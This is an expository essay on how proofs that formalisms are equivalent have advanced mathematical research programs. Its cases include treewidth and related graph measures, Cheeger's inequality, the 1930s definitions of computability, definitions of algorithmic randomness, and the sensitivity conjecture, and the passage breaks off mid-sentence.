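# When proving two formalisms equivalent has advanced a theoretical research program

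## What it means for two formalisms to be equivalent, and up to what loss

A formalism is a system of definitions and rules that makes an informal notion exact. Informal notions such as "computable", "random" and "well connected" each have several formalisms, because people started from different intuitions or had different uses in mind. A proof that these definitions agree is called an equivalence theorem. Some equivalence theorems are foundational to a field. For example, the logicians who defined computability in 1936 did so in very different ways, and found that they had all picked out the same functions. Other equivalence theorems are correct but have had very little effect.

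In the cleanest case, the theorem is a characterization, which restates a definition as a different condition that exactly the same objects satisfy. For example, a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its decimal digits is divisible by 3. The digit test is easier to do mentally than division.

Many equivalences that theorists use are looser. Two quantities are equivalent up to bounds when each bounds the other with a stated loss. The loss is how much the error or required resources can grow when a statement is translated from one formalism to the other. *Parameters Tied to Treewidth* (Harvey and Wood, 2013) gives a general definition for graphs (networks of vertices and edges). Two numerical measures α and β are "tied" if there is one function f such that α(G) ≤ f(β(G)) and β(G) ≤ f(α(G)) for every graph G. The usefulness of the equivalence then depends mostly on how fast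 f grows.

### From exact agreement to exponential loss

Treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, is equivalent to several other measures, with different amounts of loss. Its definition uses overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, that cover the graph and are placed at the nodes of a tree. The two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest possible width. A tree has treewidth 1, and a complete graph on n vertices, in which every two vertices are neighbours, has treewidth n − 1. Computer scientists care about treewidth because many problems that are hard on graphs in general become easy when it is small.

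Seymour and Thomas proved that the treewidth of a graph exactly equals the largest order of a bramble in it, minus one. A bramble is a collection of connected pieces of the graph, any two of which overlap or have an edge between them, and its order is the smallest number of vertices that meets every piece. The original definition of treewidth is a minimum over arrangements of bags, so a suitable arrangement can show that a treewidth is at most 7, but the definition offers no comparable way to demonstrate a lower bound. The bramble definition is a maximum, so a bramble of order 8 shows that the treewidth is at least 7.

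Branchwidth is a related measure that splits up a graph's edges, whereas treewidth groups its vertices. The two measures agree only up to a constant factor. Apart from some trivial cases, treewidth plus one lies between the branchwidth and 3/2 times the branchwidth. The complete graph on 99 vertices reaches the upper bound, with treewidth 98 and branchwidth 66.

Treewidth is equivalent, up to a polynomial loss, to the size of the graph's largest "grid minor", the largest square grid obtainable by deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges. A large grid forces large treewidth. Robertson and Seymour proved the converse, but for a long time the known bounds were worse than exponential. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) traces how the treewidth known to guarantee a g × g grid fell to about g⁹⁸, then g³⁶, g¹⁹ and, in that paper, g⁹. This bound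 can't fall below roughly g² log g, so the two quantities can't be equivalent up to a constant factor.

An equivalence with exponential loss can still be useful. Treewidth is of little help on graphs with many edges, so graph theorists introduced clique-width, which can stay small on dense graphs. They had fast algorithms for graphs of small clique-width, but the algorithms needed a suitable decomposition as input, and there was no efficient way to find one. Rank-width made it possible to find one. To define rank-width, one repeatedly splits the vertices in two and scores each split by the rank of the 0-1 matrix that records which edges cross it. A graph of rank-width k has clique-width between k and 2^(k+1) − 1 (Oum, 2016, *Rank-width*). The exponential is close to unavoidable, since some graphs have rank-width at most 21 and clique-width at least 512. But for each fixed k, a polynomial-time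 algorithm finds a rank-width decomposition, which can then be converted into a clique-width decomposition that the earlier algorithms can use. A loss that depends only on k therefore doesn't affect whether a problem can be solved efficiently on all graphs of bounded width, though it may make the actual running times impractical.

Losses also accumulate across a chain of equivalences. If α is at most the square of β, and β is at most the square of γ, then α is at most the fourth power of γ. The final bound can be too loose to be useful even when the loss at each step is acceptable.

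### Procedures and bare existence

An equivalence is constructive when its proof gives a procedure for turning an object of one kind into an object of the other. The conversion from rank-width to clique-width is constructive. By contrast, Robertson and Seymour's Graph Minor Theorem shows that any class of graphs closed under deletion and contraction, other than the class of all graphs, can be characterized by a finite list of forbidden minors, but its proof does not provide the list. A graph belongs to the class exactly when it contains none of those minors.

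Finding a grid by a known procedure once seemed to require far larger treewidth than proving that the grid exists. *Polynomial Bounds for the Graph Minor Structure Theorem* (2025) reports that, ignoring logarithmic factors, treewidth of order k⁹ was enough for a k × k grid to exist, while the known procedure for finding one needed order k⁹⁸. *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (2026) then gave a randomized polynomial-time procedure that needs only about the sixth power and produces an explicit grid with probability at least 2/3. This improves even on a proof from earlier in 2026 that has exponent eight and shows only existence, so most of the apparent gap between finding a grid and proving it exists came from the methods of proof.

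### Relations that resemble equivalence

Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687, and nobody counts its eighteenth-century English and French translations as new theories. A change of mathematical notation doesn't create a new theory either, since it only replaces each symbol with another and needs no theorem. But it can be hard to tell a new notation from a new theory. Lagrange's mechanics of 1788 starts from a function related to a system's energy, while Newton's starts from forces, and in standard cases the two yield the same equations of motion. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, leaves open whether Lagrange had a new theory, but grants that Lagrange's methods solve more problems than Newton's, or at least solve some more easily.

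Some implications between measures hold in only one direction. Pathwidth is treewidth with the decomposition tree restricted to a path, so small pathwidth implies small treewidth. The converse is false because every tree has treewidth at most 1, but trees can have arbitrarily large pathwidth. No function f, however fast it grows, can therefore bound pathwidth by f(treewidth).

A generalization can also contain two formalisms without making them equivalent. Early quantum physicists described matter as waves and as particles, and modern quantum mechanics kept features of both pictures, but the two had never been finished theories that someone could translate into each other. Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, by contrast, were both worked out, and von Neumann argued that they were equivalent. An analogy is a weaker relation still. The analogy between whole numbers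 and polynomials over a finite field suggests which theorems should be true, but it does not turn a proof about one into a proof about the other.

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much two theories must share to be equivalent. Matching predictions seem insufficient. Physicists widely take Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics to agree on every measurement, but few would call them one theory, since only Bohmian mechanics gives particles exact positions at all times. Glymour proposed a stricter test, which requires that each theory's sentences be translatable into the other's in a way that preserves truth. The usual form of Newtonian gravity, with a force field, is not equivalent by that test to a version in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime, because many force fields correspond to one curved geometry. Weatherall objected that the same reasoning would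 separate two versions of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably. He suggested that a description translated into the other theory and back need only match the original up to differences that physicists already treat as immaterial.

Formal tests can also be too permissive. The mathematics of Brownian motion can model both the position of a pollen grain in water and the price of a share, so a formal test could count the two models as equivalent even though they describe different things. A correct equivalence proof shows that particular features are preserved, but not that they are the features someone needs.

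### A worked case: Cheeger's inequality

Cheeger's inequality relates two precise measures of how well connected a graph is. One measure counts edges. For a set S of vertices, the relevant ratio is the number of edges leaving S divided by the sum of the degrees in S, where the degree of a vertex is the number of edges at it. The conductance h of the graph is the smallest such ratio over all non-empty sets that hold at most half the total degree. A small h means the graph has a bottleneck.

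The other way is algebraic. If every vertex has d neighbours, the normalized Laplacian is the matrix I − A/d, where I is the identity matrix and A has a 1 in row i, column j when vertices i and j are neighbours and a 0 otherwise. (For uneven degrees it is I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), with the degrees on the diagonal of D.) Its smallest eigenvalue is 0. Let λ be the second smallest. A graph falls into separate pieces exactly when λ = 0, which is also exactly when h = 0, and the inequality extends this agreement to graphs that are nearly disconnected:

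λ/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ)

Cheeger proved a version of the inequality for curved spaces in 1970. Several people proved it for graphs in the 1980s, motivated by random walks and highly connected sparse graphs. Finding h exactly is NP-hard, but λ is easy to compute.

The proof in the lecture notes *Cheeger's Inequality* starts from a formula for λ. Each vertex i gets a number xᵢ, and the numbers must sum to zero without all being zero. Then λ is the smallest possible value of the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges, divided by d times the sum of the xᵢ². For the left-hand bound, the proof takes the set S with the worst bottleneck and gives its members the value 1/|S| and all other vertices −1/|V∖S|, where V is the set of all vertices. Only the edges that leave S contribute, and the quotient is at most 2h. For the right-hand bound, the proof orders the vertices by the numbers that achieve λ and tries a cut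 at each point in the order. If the formula used the distances |xᵢ − xⱼ|, some cut would do as well as the formula's value. Because the formula uses squared distances, the proof has to pass between the two with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces the square root.

Trevisan (2011), in *Graph Partitioning and Expanders*, computes the eigenvalues of two families of graphs at opposite ends of the inequality. A cycle of n vertices has λ = 1 − cos(2π/n). For even n, the best cut splits the cycle into two equal arcs, so the conductance h is 2/n. The vertices of the d-dimensional hypercube are the d-bit strings, and an edge joins any two that differ in one bit. The hypercube has λ = 2/d, and a cut along a single bit gives h = 1/d.

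| Graph | λ | λ/2 | h | √(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, 100 vertices | 0.00197 | 0.00099 | 0.02 | 0.063 |
| Cycle, 1,000 vertices | 0.0000197 | 0.0000099 | 0.002 | 0.0063 |
| Hypercube, dimension 1,014 | 0.00197 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 0.063 |

The small cycle and the hypercube have the same λ to three significant figures, but their conductances differ by a factor of 20. Someone who knows only λ cannot tell them apart. Making the cycle ten times longer divides h by ten and λ by a hundred, so the ratio h/λ grows without limit as the cycle lengthens, and no proof could replace the square root with a constant factor.

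The right-hand half of the proof is also an algorithm, spectral partitioning, which computes the eigenvector, sorts the vertices by their values in it, and keeps the lowest-conductance cut that splits the sorted list in two. People use it to segment images and cluster data, mainly because it works well in practice. The inequality guarantees that the cut has conductance at most 2√h, but this guarantee can be weak when h is tiny. *Cheeger's Inequality* describes two n-vertex cycles, with a very light edge joining each vertex to its counterpart in the other cycle. The best cut separates the cycles and has conductance of order 1/n². But the eigenvector has the same value at both ends of each light edge, so every cut the algorithm tries goes through both cycles and has conductance of order at least 1/n.

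### Four signs of progress

A research program is a line of work held together by shared definitions, problems and methods. Four things would show that an equivalence proof had moved one forward:

- an open problem solved, where the original formalism had not been enough;
- a new method, which people go on to use elsewhere;
- a concept settled, so that researchers stop disputing the definition and build on it;
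- a wrong line dropped, because the equivalence exposes a supposed alternative as the same thing, or as subject to a known impossibility.

Rank-width and Cheeger's inequality both contributed methods. It is harder to judge whether an equivalence has helped settle a concept. Paul, Protopapas and Thilikos (2023), in *An Overview of Universal Obstructions for Graph Parameters*, note that at least 15 measures are equal or equivalent to treewidth and take this number as a strong sign of its importance. They may be right, but the causation may run the other way. Graph theorists had good reason to invent variations on a measure that was already useful, and a count of equivalent definitions can't distinguish between these explanations.

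The signs draw partly on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) calls a series of theories progressive when each has more content than the last and some of the extra content yields new facts. Otherwise the series is degenerating, and he counts mere "linguistic reinterpretation" as degenerating too. Mathematics makes no empirical predictions, so the test needs adapting, and Lakatos adapted it himself when he judged Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of scientific confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he complained that Carnap began with how evidence supports scientific theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's school kept solving problems, but more and more of them were problems it had created itself. Lakatos did not object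 to changing problems if the new one was more interesting. An equivalence theorem whose only consequences are further equivalence theorems would fail this test.

Such verdicts can go out of date. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, classed the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ as degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental explanation became the leading one. Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists used such labels to decide what to abandon, they would end programs that would have recovered, and that the labels otherwise had no clear purpose. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. On that view, a record of which equivalence proofs advanced their programs can help grade past work, but telling theorists what to prove next requires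 a further argument.

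## Independent definitions that turned out to agree

Computability is the best-known case in which an equivalence helped settle a concept. Many people have taken the agreement among the 1930s definitions as evidence that they are correct, which is a stronger claim than equivalence.

### Three definitions of computability

An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow without any insight, and that gives the right answer after finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. People can usually recognize an effective method, so for a long time nobody needed a definition. But the mathematician David Hilbert wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable, and showing that none exists requires an exact definition.

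Alonzo Church's definition came from the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that he taught at Princeton in 1931. The expression λx[x + 1] names the function that adds one to its argument. The pure λ-calculus has only variables and two operations, forming a function and applying it to an argument, so numbers and addition must themselves be written as formulas. The number 2 is λfx.f(f(x)), which applies a function f twice. Calculating means substituting arguments for variables until no substitutions remain. A function on the positive integers is λ-definable if some formula, applied to the formula for n, always reduces to the formula for the function's value at n.

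Church designed the λ-calculus as part of a larger system of logic, which turned out to be inconsistent, and not as a theory of computation. His student Stephen Kleene at first had trouble defining even the predecessor function, which subtracts one, and Church had almost convinced himself that no λ-definition of it existed. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that the solution came to him at the dentist's in early 1932. It starts with the triple (1, 1, 1). Each step shifts the entries to the left and adds a last entry one larger than before, which gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on. The nth triple after the starting one begins with the predecessor of n (taking 1 as its own predecessor). Kleene went on to find definitions for one calculable function after another, and Church proposed that the λ-definable functions were all the effectively calculable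 ones. Kleene tried to refute this by constructing a function that differed from every λ-definable function somewhere. He soon saw that the construction could not be carried out effectively, and he became a supporter of the proposal overnight.

Kurt Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In lectures in 1934, he gave his own definition, based on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a finite set of equations lets one deduce exactly one value for each argument by substitution and replacement. For example, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 define addition. Gödel was not yet convinced that his definition covered every calculable function.

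Alan Turing was working in Cambridge without knowing about any of this. He defined a function as computable if an imaginary machine can produce its values. The machine has finitely many internal states, and it reads and writes symbols one square at a time on an unlimited tape.

Church and Kleene published proofs in 1936 that the λ-definable and general recursive functions are the same. Turing learned of Church's work just as he was about to submit his own paper, *On Computable Numbers* (1936). The paper describes Church's notion as equivalent to Turing's but "very differently defined", and outlines the proof in an appendix. Turing's *Computability and λ-definability* (1937) gives the details, proving that machines can compute every λ-definable function and that every function they compute is general recursive. Since Kleene had already shown that general recursive functions are λ-definable,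 all three definitions pick out the same functions.

### From equations to λ-formulas

Kleene's translation from equations to λ-formulas is a constructive equivalence. In the version he came to prefer, it has four steps:

1. Assign a code number to every finite list of equations, as Gödel had done for proofs in 1931. Every possible deduction then corresponds to a whole number.
2. Define a relation T(e, x, y), which holds when y codes a correct deduction of a value for f(x) from the equations with code e. Checking this takes only "primitive recursive" arithmetic, in which the number of repetitions is known in advance.
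3. Try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until T holds, and extract the value from the deduction with another primitive recursive function, U. This gives f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)), where μy means "the least y such that".
4. Write the result as a λ-formula. Kleene already had λ-formulas for primitive recursion. He also had one for the search, which reduces to k if k passes the test and otherwise to a copy of itself that tries k + 1.

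The method relies on few properties specific to equations. It works for any formalism whose individual steps can be checked in primitive recursive arithmetic, so it also applies to λ-reductions and Turing machine moves.

### What became possible afterwards

Church and Turing each proved that no procedure in his own formalism decides provability in first-order logic, and neither proof relied on the equivalence. The equivalence was useful afterwards because an impossibility proved in one model, such as Turing machines, now also held in the other models, such as the λ-calculus.

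The equivalence also let people choose the most convenient model for each task. Kleene's recursion theorem, for example, says roughly that a program can use its own text. He first proved it in the λ-calculus. When he needed it in 1936 for partial recursive functions, which may have no value for some arguments, he remembered the earlier theorem and found a proof less than a line long. He used it again in 1951 to study self-reproducing automata.

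The largest practical change was in how people write proofs. An author who needs to show that a function is computable now describes a procedure in ordinary language and concludes that the function is computable "by Church's thesis". The thesis is that every effectively calculable function is λ-definable, or equivalently, computable by a Turing machine. In most such proofs the author could write out the machine, so the phrase is shorthand for a routine construction. Because the models define the same class of functions, the author doesn't need to say which model the construction would use.

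### The argument from confluence

Church cited the equivalence of λ-definability and recursiveness as support for his thesis. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, later called this the "argument by confluence". Written out, it has four premises:

1. Each definition is a reasonable attempt to make effective calculability exact.
2. The definitions came from different starting points, so any errors in them would probably differ.
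3. The definitions pick out the same functions.
4. Definitions with different errors would be unlikely to pick out the same functions.

The definitions therefore probably have no such error, though only their agreement is a theorem. Kleene strengthened the argument in 1952 by adding Turing machines and several other characterizations to the list, and people have added more since.

The history only partly supports the claim that the definitions had different starting points. Church developed his notation for another purpose, and Turing worked separately. But Gödel produced his definition after rejecting Church's, and Church had promised to prove that λ-definability included any plausible alternative Gödel could offer. In 1936 Emil Post published a model very close to Turing's, independently of Turing but not of the Princeton group. Anyone who proposed a definition after 1936 knew which functions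 it ought to compute, and would probably have tried to fix it if it missed any.

Kleene's translation also makes the agreement less surprising. Any formalism whose steps are simple enough to check, and which allows an unlimited search, defines the same functions. A long list of such formalisms is therefore little evidence that all effective methods have steps of this kind. Church ran into this problem in a separate argument for his thesis, about functions calculable within a logic, where he had to assume that each rule of the logic was a recursive operation. Wilfried Sieg has called this step the "stumbling block".

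The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) collects several objections along these lines. Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, and Elliott Mendelson pointed out that the equivalent definitions might all describe something merely related to effective calculability. An earlier example is the primitive recursive functions, which once looked like a candidate for all the calculable functions, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class in 1928. That class also has several equivalent definitions, one of which is that it contains exactly the functions computed by programs in which every loop has its number of repetitions fixed before it starts. Someone arguing from the confluence of those definitions would have wrongly concluded that the class contains every calculable function.

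Gödel changed his mind because of Turing's analysis of a person calculating by hand, not because of the equivalence. Turing argued that such a person has finitely many relevant states of mind and can distinguish only finitely many symbols. The person can take in a limited number of squares at once, move a limited distance to look at new ones, and change one symbol at a time. Turing then showed that a machine could imitate each of these features. For anyone uneasy about "states of mind", he said that a written note could replace them, with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. Gödel called the analysis "correct … beyond any doubt", but later objected that Turing had ignored the mind's capacity to develop, and thought that the number of distinguishable states might grow without limit. Turing himself regarded every argument for the thesis as ultimately an appeal to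 intuition.

Turing's analysis seems to be the better evidence that the concept of an effective method had been captured, because it gives a reason to expect that no such method falls outside the definition. Because the definitions were equivalent, anyone who accepted Turing's account of calculation also had to accept λ-definability and general recursiveness, along with everything already proved about them. In 1946 Gödel attributed much of the importance of Turing's concept to its independence from the choice of formalism, whereas provability is always relative to a particular system.

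The definitions describe what a person can calculate by following rules, so their equivalence doesn't establish what machines that work in some other way can do. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrongly took it to show that Turing machines can do whatever any machine can do.

### Three definitions of a random sequence

Three definitions of randomness for infinite sequences of bits, each based on a different intuition, turned out to agree. Probability theory does not itself supply such a definition, because it describes the process that generates outcomes and does not classify individual outcomes as random. For a fair coin, a thousand heads in a row is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of a thousand tosses, even though it looks like the result of cheating and most other sequences do not.

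One intuition is that a random sequence has no rare, detectable regularity. Per Martin-Löf made this exact with tests. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, … such that a sequence of fair coin tosses is in Uₘ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A single program must also list, for each set, the finite prefixes that put a sequence in it. A sequence fails the test if it is in every Uₘ. For example, let Uₘ contain the sequences whose first m even-numbered bits are all 0. A sequence with 0 at every even position fails this test. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no Martin-Löf test.

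Another intuition is that random sequences have no short description. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the string s, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A sequence x₁x₂x₃… is incompressible if there is a constant c such that K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − c for every n.

The remaining intuition is that nobody can get rich by betting on a random sequence. A gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets at even odds on each successive bit. The gambler wins if the capital grows without limit. A sequence is random if no permitted strategy wins on it.

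*Notes on random reals* (2012) connects compression with tests by showing that strings that can be shortened by at least k bits are rare. Suppose b is such a string, with length |b| and a program of length at most |b| − k. Coin tosses begin with b with probability 2^(−|b|), which is at most 2⁻ᵏ times 2^(−program length). Because no program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−program length) add up to at most 1. The total probability of all such strings is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ, and they form level k of a Martin-Löf test. Any sequence with prefixes that can be shortened by arbitrarily many bits fails this test.

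In the other direction, a test gives a method of compression. For each m ≥ 1, a list of non-overlapping prefixes makes up U₂ₘ, and each prefix b is assigned a codeword of length |b| − m. The values of 2^(−codeword length) add up to at most 2ᵐ × 2^(−2m) = 2⁻ᵐ for each m, and so to at most 1 over all m. This guarantees that a code with these lengths exists in which no codeword begins another. A sequence that fails the test has a prefix in the list for every m, so the code can compress its prefixes by any desired number of bits, apart from a fixed number of bits for the decoder.

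Tests and betting strategies can be converted into each other in a similar way. A gambler who plays at fair odds multiplies the initial capital by 2ᵐ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, so the sequences on which this happens can serve as level m of a test. Conversely, a test with levels Uₘ gives a betting strategy in which the gambler's capital after a prefix w is the sum, over all m, of the probability that coin tosses starting with w land in Uₘ. The initial capital is at most 1. A sequence that fails the test lies in every Uₘ, and each term reaches 1 once the prefix guarantees membership in Uₘ, so the capital grows without limit.

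In this last construction, the program that lists Uₘ might add more prefixes at any point, so the gambler can only approximate the capital from below and may never know how close the approximation is. The definitions agree only if the permitted strategies include these "lower semicomputable" ones.

### What the O(1) hides

The length K of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program in the new language that interprets the old one. This doesn't affect which infinite sequences are random, since the definition allows any constant c. But it leaves the randomness of a single 100-bit string undefined, because the constant could be larger than 100.

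Results about finite random strings can therefore concern one particular machine. Milovanov's *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) calls a string random when no shorter program outputs it. It uses plain complexity, which allows one program to be the beginning of another. Milovanov constructed a universal machine for which no polynomial-time procedure can decide which programs halt, even with access to the machine's list of random strings. The O(1) bound on the difference between machines does not transfer this result to other machines, since a shift of even one bit changes which strings are on the list.

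The choice between prefix-free and plain complexity matters for infinite sequences as well. Under plain complexity, no infinite sequence has all its prefixes incompressible up to a constant. Miller's *Every 2-Random Real Is Kolmogorov Random* and earlier work by others together proved that requiring this of only infinitely many prefixes gives 2-randomness, which is strictly stronger than Martin-Löf randomness. Incompressibility therefore agrees with Martin-Löf's definition only under a suitable measure of complexity.

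### The definitions that did not agree

In 1971, Claus-Peter Schnorr objected to the lower semicomputable strategies, arguing that a gambler who cannot work out the current capital isn't following a usable strategy. He proposed two alternatives. Computable randomness uses only gamblers whose capital a program can calculate, and Schnorr randomness uses only tests for which a program can calculate the probability of each level to any accuracy. Both are weaker than Martin-Löf randomness, meaning that more sequences satisfy them.

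Later researchers looked for a way to meet Schnorr's objection and still arrive at Martin-Löf's definition. In 1998 Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky let a computable gambler choose the order in which to look at the bits and look ahead without betting. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no such gambler wins on it. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*, noted that if this notion equalled Martin-Löf randomness, that would be a striking argument against Schnorr's criticism, but reported that most researchers expected the two to differ.

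Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is close to Martin-Löf randomness. If a sequence isn't Martin-Löf random, it has prefixes that can be compressed by any number of bits. Muchnik showed that a gambler who chooses the order in which to bet on the bits can win whenever a program can locate such prefixes. Merkle and colleagues proved that if a program splits the positions of a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two infinite sets, the bits in at least one of the sets form a Martin-Löf random sequence. Petrović (2026) went further in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, showing that certain computable rules for picking out bits always extract a Martin-Löf random sequence from a Kolmogorov–Loveland random one.

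In November 2026, Liu and Meng proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger than Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness, settling the question of whether the two are equivalent. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help find the construction and develop the proof.

Liu and Meng start with three bits that are otherwise fair but always have an even sum. A test can check the sum after all three bits are known. A gambler who has read two of them can double the capital on the third, but only by knowing which three bits are involved before reading it. Liu and Meng impose many such parity equations on infinitely many separate blocks of bits. Coin tosses satisfy r independent equations with probability 2⁻ʳ, and only 2ᵈ programs of length d could describe the equations. When r is much larger than d, a single Martin-Löf test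 can include every system that such a program describes, without identifying the one in use.

The construction defeats the gamblers by choosing the kth block from a long list of candidates, where each position appears in few of them. Averaged over the list, the first k gamblers stake very little on the bits that the equations determine, so at least one candidate works against all of them. Specifying that candidate takes only on the order of log r bits, which keeps the description short enough for the test. The resulting sequences fail the test, but with probability 1 no computable gambler wins on them.

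This leaves the following order, in which each notion is strictly stronger than the one below it:

| Notion | What a random sequence must withstand |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | Every Martin-Löf test, or every lower semicomputable betting strategy |
| Kolmogorov–Loveland | Every computable gambler who may choose the order of the bits |
| Computable | Every computable gambler who takes the bits in order |
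| Schnorr | Every Martin-Löf test whose levels have computable probabilities |

The differences have also been productive. A survey by Downey, Hirschfeldt and colleagues covers several of these weaker notions alongside Martin-Löf's, and some of them correspond to theorems in other fields. For example, Brattka, Miller and Nies proved that a number between 0 and 1 has a computably random binary expansion exactly when every computable non-decreasing function has a derivative at that number. Replacing non-decreasing functions with functions of bounded variation gives Martin-Löf randomness. If researchers had taken the agreement of the three original definitions as proof that there was only one notion of randomness, they would have had less reason to look for such results.

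Counting only the three equivalent definitions of randomness also overstates the case for them, because other reasonable definitions gave different answers. Computability does much better in this respect, since the serious attempts from 1936 onward to define effective calculability have all produced the same functions. Turing's analysis also persuaded nearly everyone that one definition of computability is correct, and nothing in the theory of randomness has done that.

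### Agreement about efficient computation

Turing machines compute the same functions as other models, but not equally fast. A machine with one tape needs time proportional to n² to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, because it has to move back and forth between the two ends. A machine with two tapes can copy the string and compare in time proportional to n. A one-tape machine can simulate T steps of a machine with several tapes in about T² steps, and it can simulate machines that jump directly to any memory location with only a polynomial slowdown.

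Such an equivalence up to polynomial bounds is enough to define a class of problems. A polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a problem solvable in polynomial time on one of these models is solvable in polynomial time on the others. Computer scientists can therefore discuss the class of such problems, called P, without specifying a machine. They still have to specify one when discussing the problems solvable in time proportional to the input length n, since simulating one model on another may increase the running time to n².

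The claim that all reasonable models agree depends partly on which models theorists count as reasonable. Suppose a machine can multiply whole numbers of any size in a single step. By starting with 2 and squaring repeatedly, it can produce a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits in n steps. A Turing machine would need more than 2ⁿ steps to write that number down. Theorists normally, and sensibly, exclude such machines as unrealistic or count operations on larger numbers as more steps.

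The extended Church–Turing thesis is a claim about physical devices. In Andrew Yao's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if any hardware computes a function in time T(n), a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. Another version allows the Turing machine to toss coins. Unlike the original thesis, the extended thesis could be false because of the laws of physics.

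Quantum computers are the main reason to doubt the extended Church–Turing thesis. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* recounts how Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm in the mid-1990s that factors large numbers in polynomial time, far faster than any known classical method. This doesn't contradict the original thesis, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one if given exponentially more time. The extended thesis would fail if large quantum computers can be built and no classical algorithm can match them. Nobody has proved that classical algorithms can't match them, and a proof would also separate P from the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a long-standing open problem. When another quantum algorithm appeared to give a speedup on optimization problems, the computer scientist Ronald de Wolf told Quanta Magazine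 that a classical algorithm might still catch up.

If quantum computers have the advantage that most experts expect, the agreement among classical models was an example of the systematic error Kreisel warned about. Those models differ in their tapes, memories and instructions, but they all describe a machine that is in one definite configuration at each step. More models of that kind could not have revealed what a machine without this restriction can do.

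## Equivalences that gave a problem to people with other tools

The agreement among the 1930s definitions of computability was mainly useful as evidence and as a convenience. Other equivalences have turned a problem that defeated one field into a problem that someone in another field solved. The sensitivity conjecture, the Kadison–Singer problem and Connes's embedding problem were all resolved this way after decades. Each solution still required new ideas and came between nine and 27 years after the translation it relied on.

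### Three measures of a Boolean function

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. For example, let f take four bits and return 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

The sensitivity s(f) is the largest number of bits, at any one input, that each change the output of f when flipped alone. At the input 1100, only the first two bits do this. No input has more such bits, so s(f) = 2.

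Block sensitivity, bs(f), allows flips of several bits at once. It is the largest number of non-overlapping blocks of bits in a single input for which flipping each block on its own changes the output. At 0000, flipping a single bit doesn't change the output of f, but flipping the first pair or the last pair does. The block sensitivity of f is also 2.

The degree of a Boolean function is the degree of the polynomial that agrees with it on every input and has no variable raised to a power above one. For f, this polynomial is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄, so f has degree 4.

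A block may consist of one bit, so block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity, but it can be larger. One function from a family Rubinstein described in 1995 takes 16 bits, arranged in four rows of four, and returns 1 when some row is 1100 or 0011. Its sensitivity is 4. Its block sensitivity is 8, because at the all-zero input each row contains two pairs of bits, and flipping either pair changes the output.

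Noam Nisan introduced block sensitivity, bs(f), in 1989 to work out how fast a certain kind of parallel computer can evaluate a function. Theorists then found that block sensitivity is equivalent, up to a polynomial loss, to the degree, to the number of input bits that an algorithm must read in the worst case, and to several other measures. Sensitivity, s(f), has the simplest definition, but nobody could show that it was equivalent to the others. Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether there is a constant C such that bs(f) ≤ s(f)^C for every f. The known bounds were far weaker. *A Tighter Relation between Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity* (2016) was an attempt to improve a bound of roughly s · 2^(s−1), which would allow a function with sensitivity 20 to have block sensitivity of about ten million.

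### A question about the hypercube

The vertices of the n-dimensional hypercube are the n-bit strings, and two vertices are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. Changing one bit changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so no two of the 2^(n−1) strings with an even number of 1s are neighbours. In 1988 Chung, Füredi, Graham and Seymour proved that in any set of 2^(n−1) + 1 vertices, some vertex has at least about ½ log₂ n neighbours in the set. They also found a set of that size in which no vertex has more than √n (rounded up) neighbours in the set. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (Karthikeyan, Sinha and Patil, 2019) works through this construction.

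In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial proved that this is the sensitivity problem in another form. Split the vertices into a set H and the rest, and let Γ(H) be the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has on its own side of the split. For any non-decreasing function h, the following two statements are equivalent:

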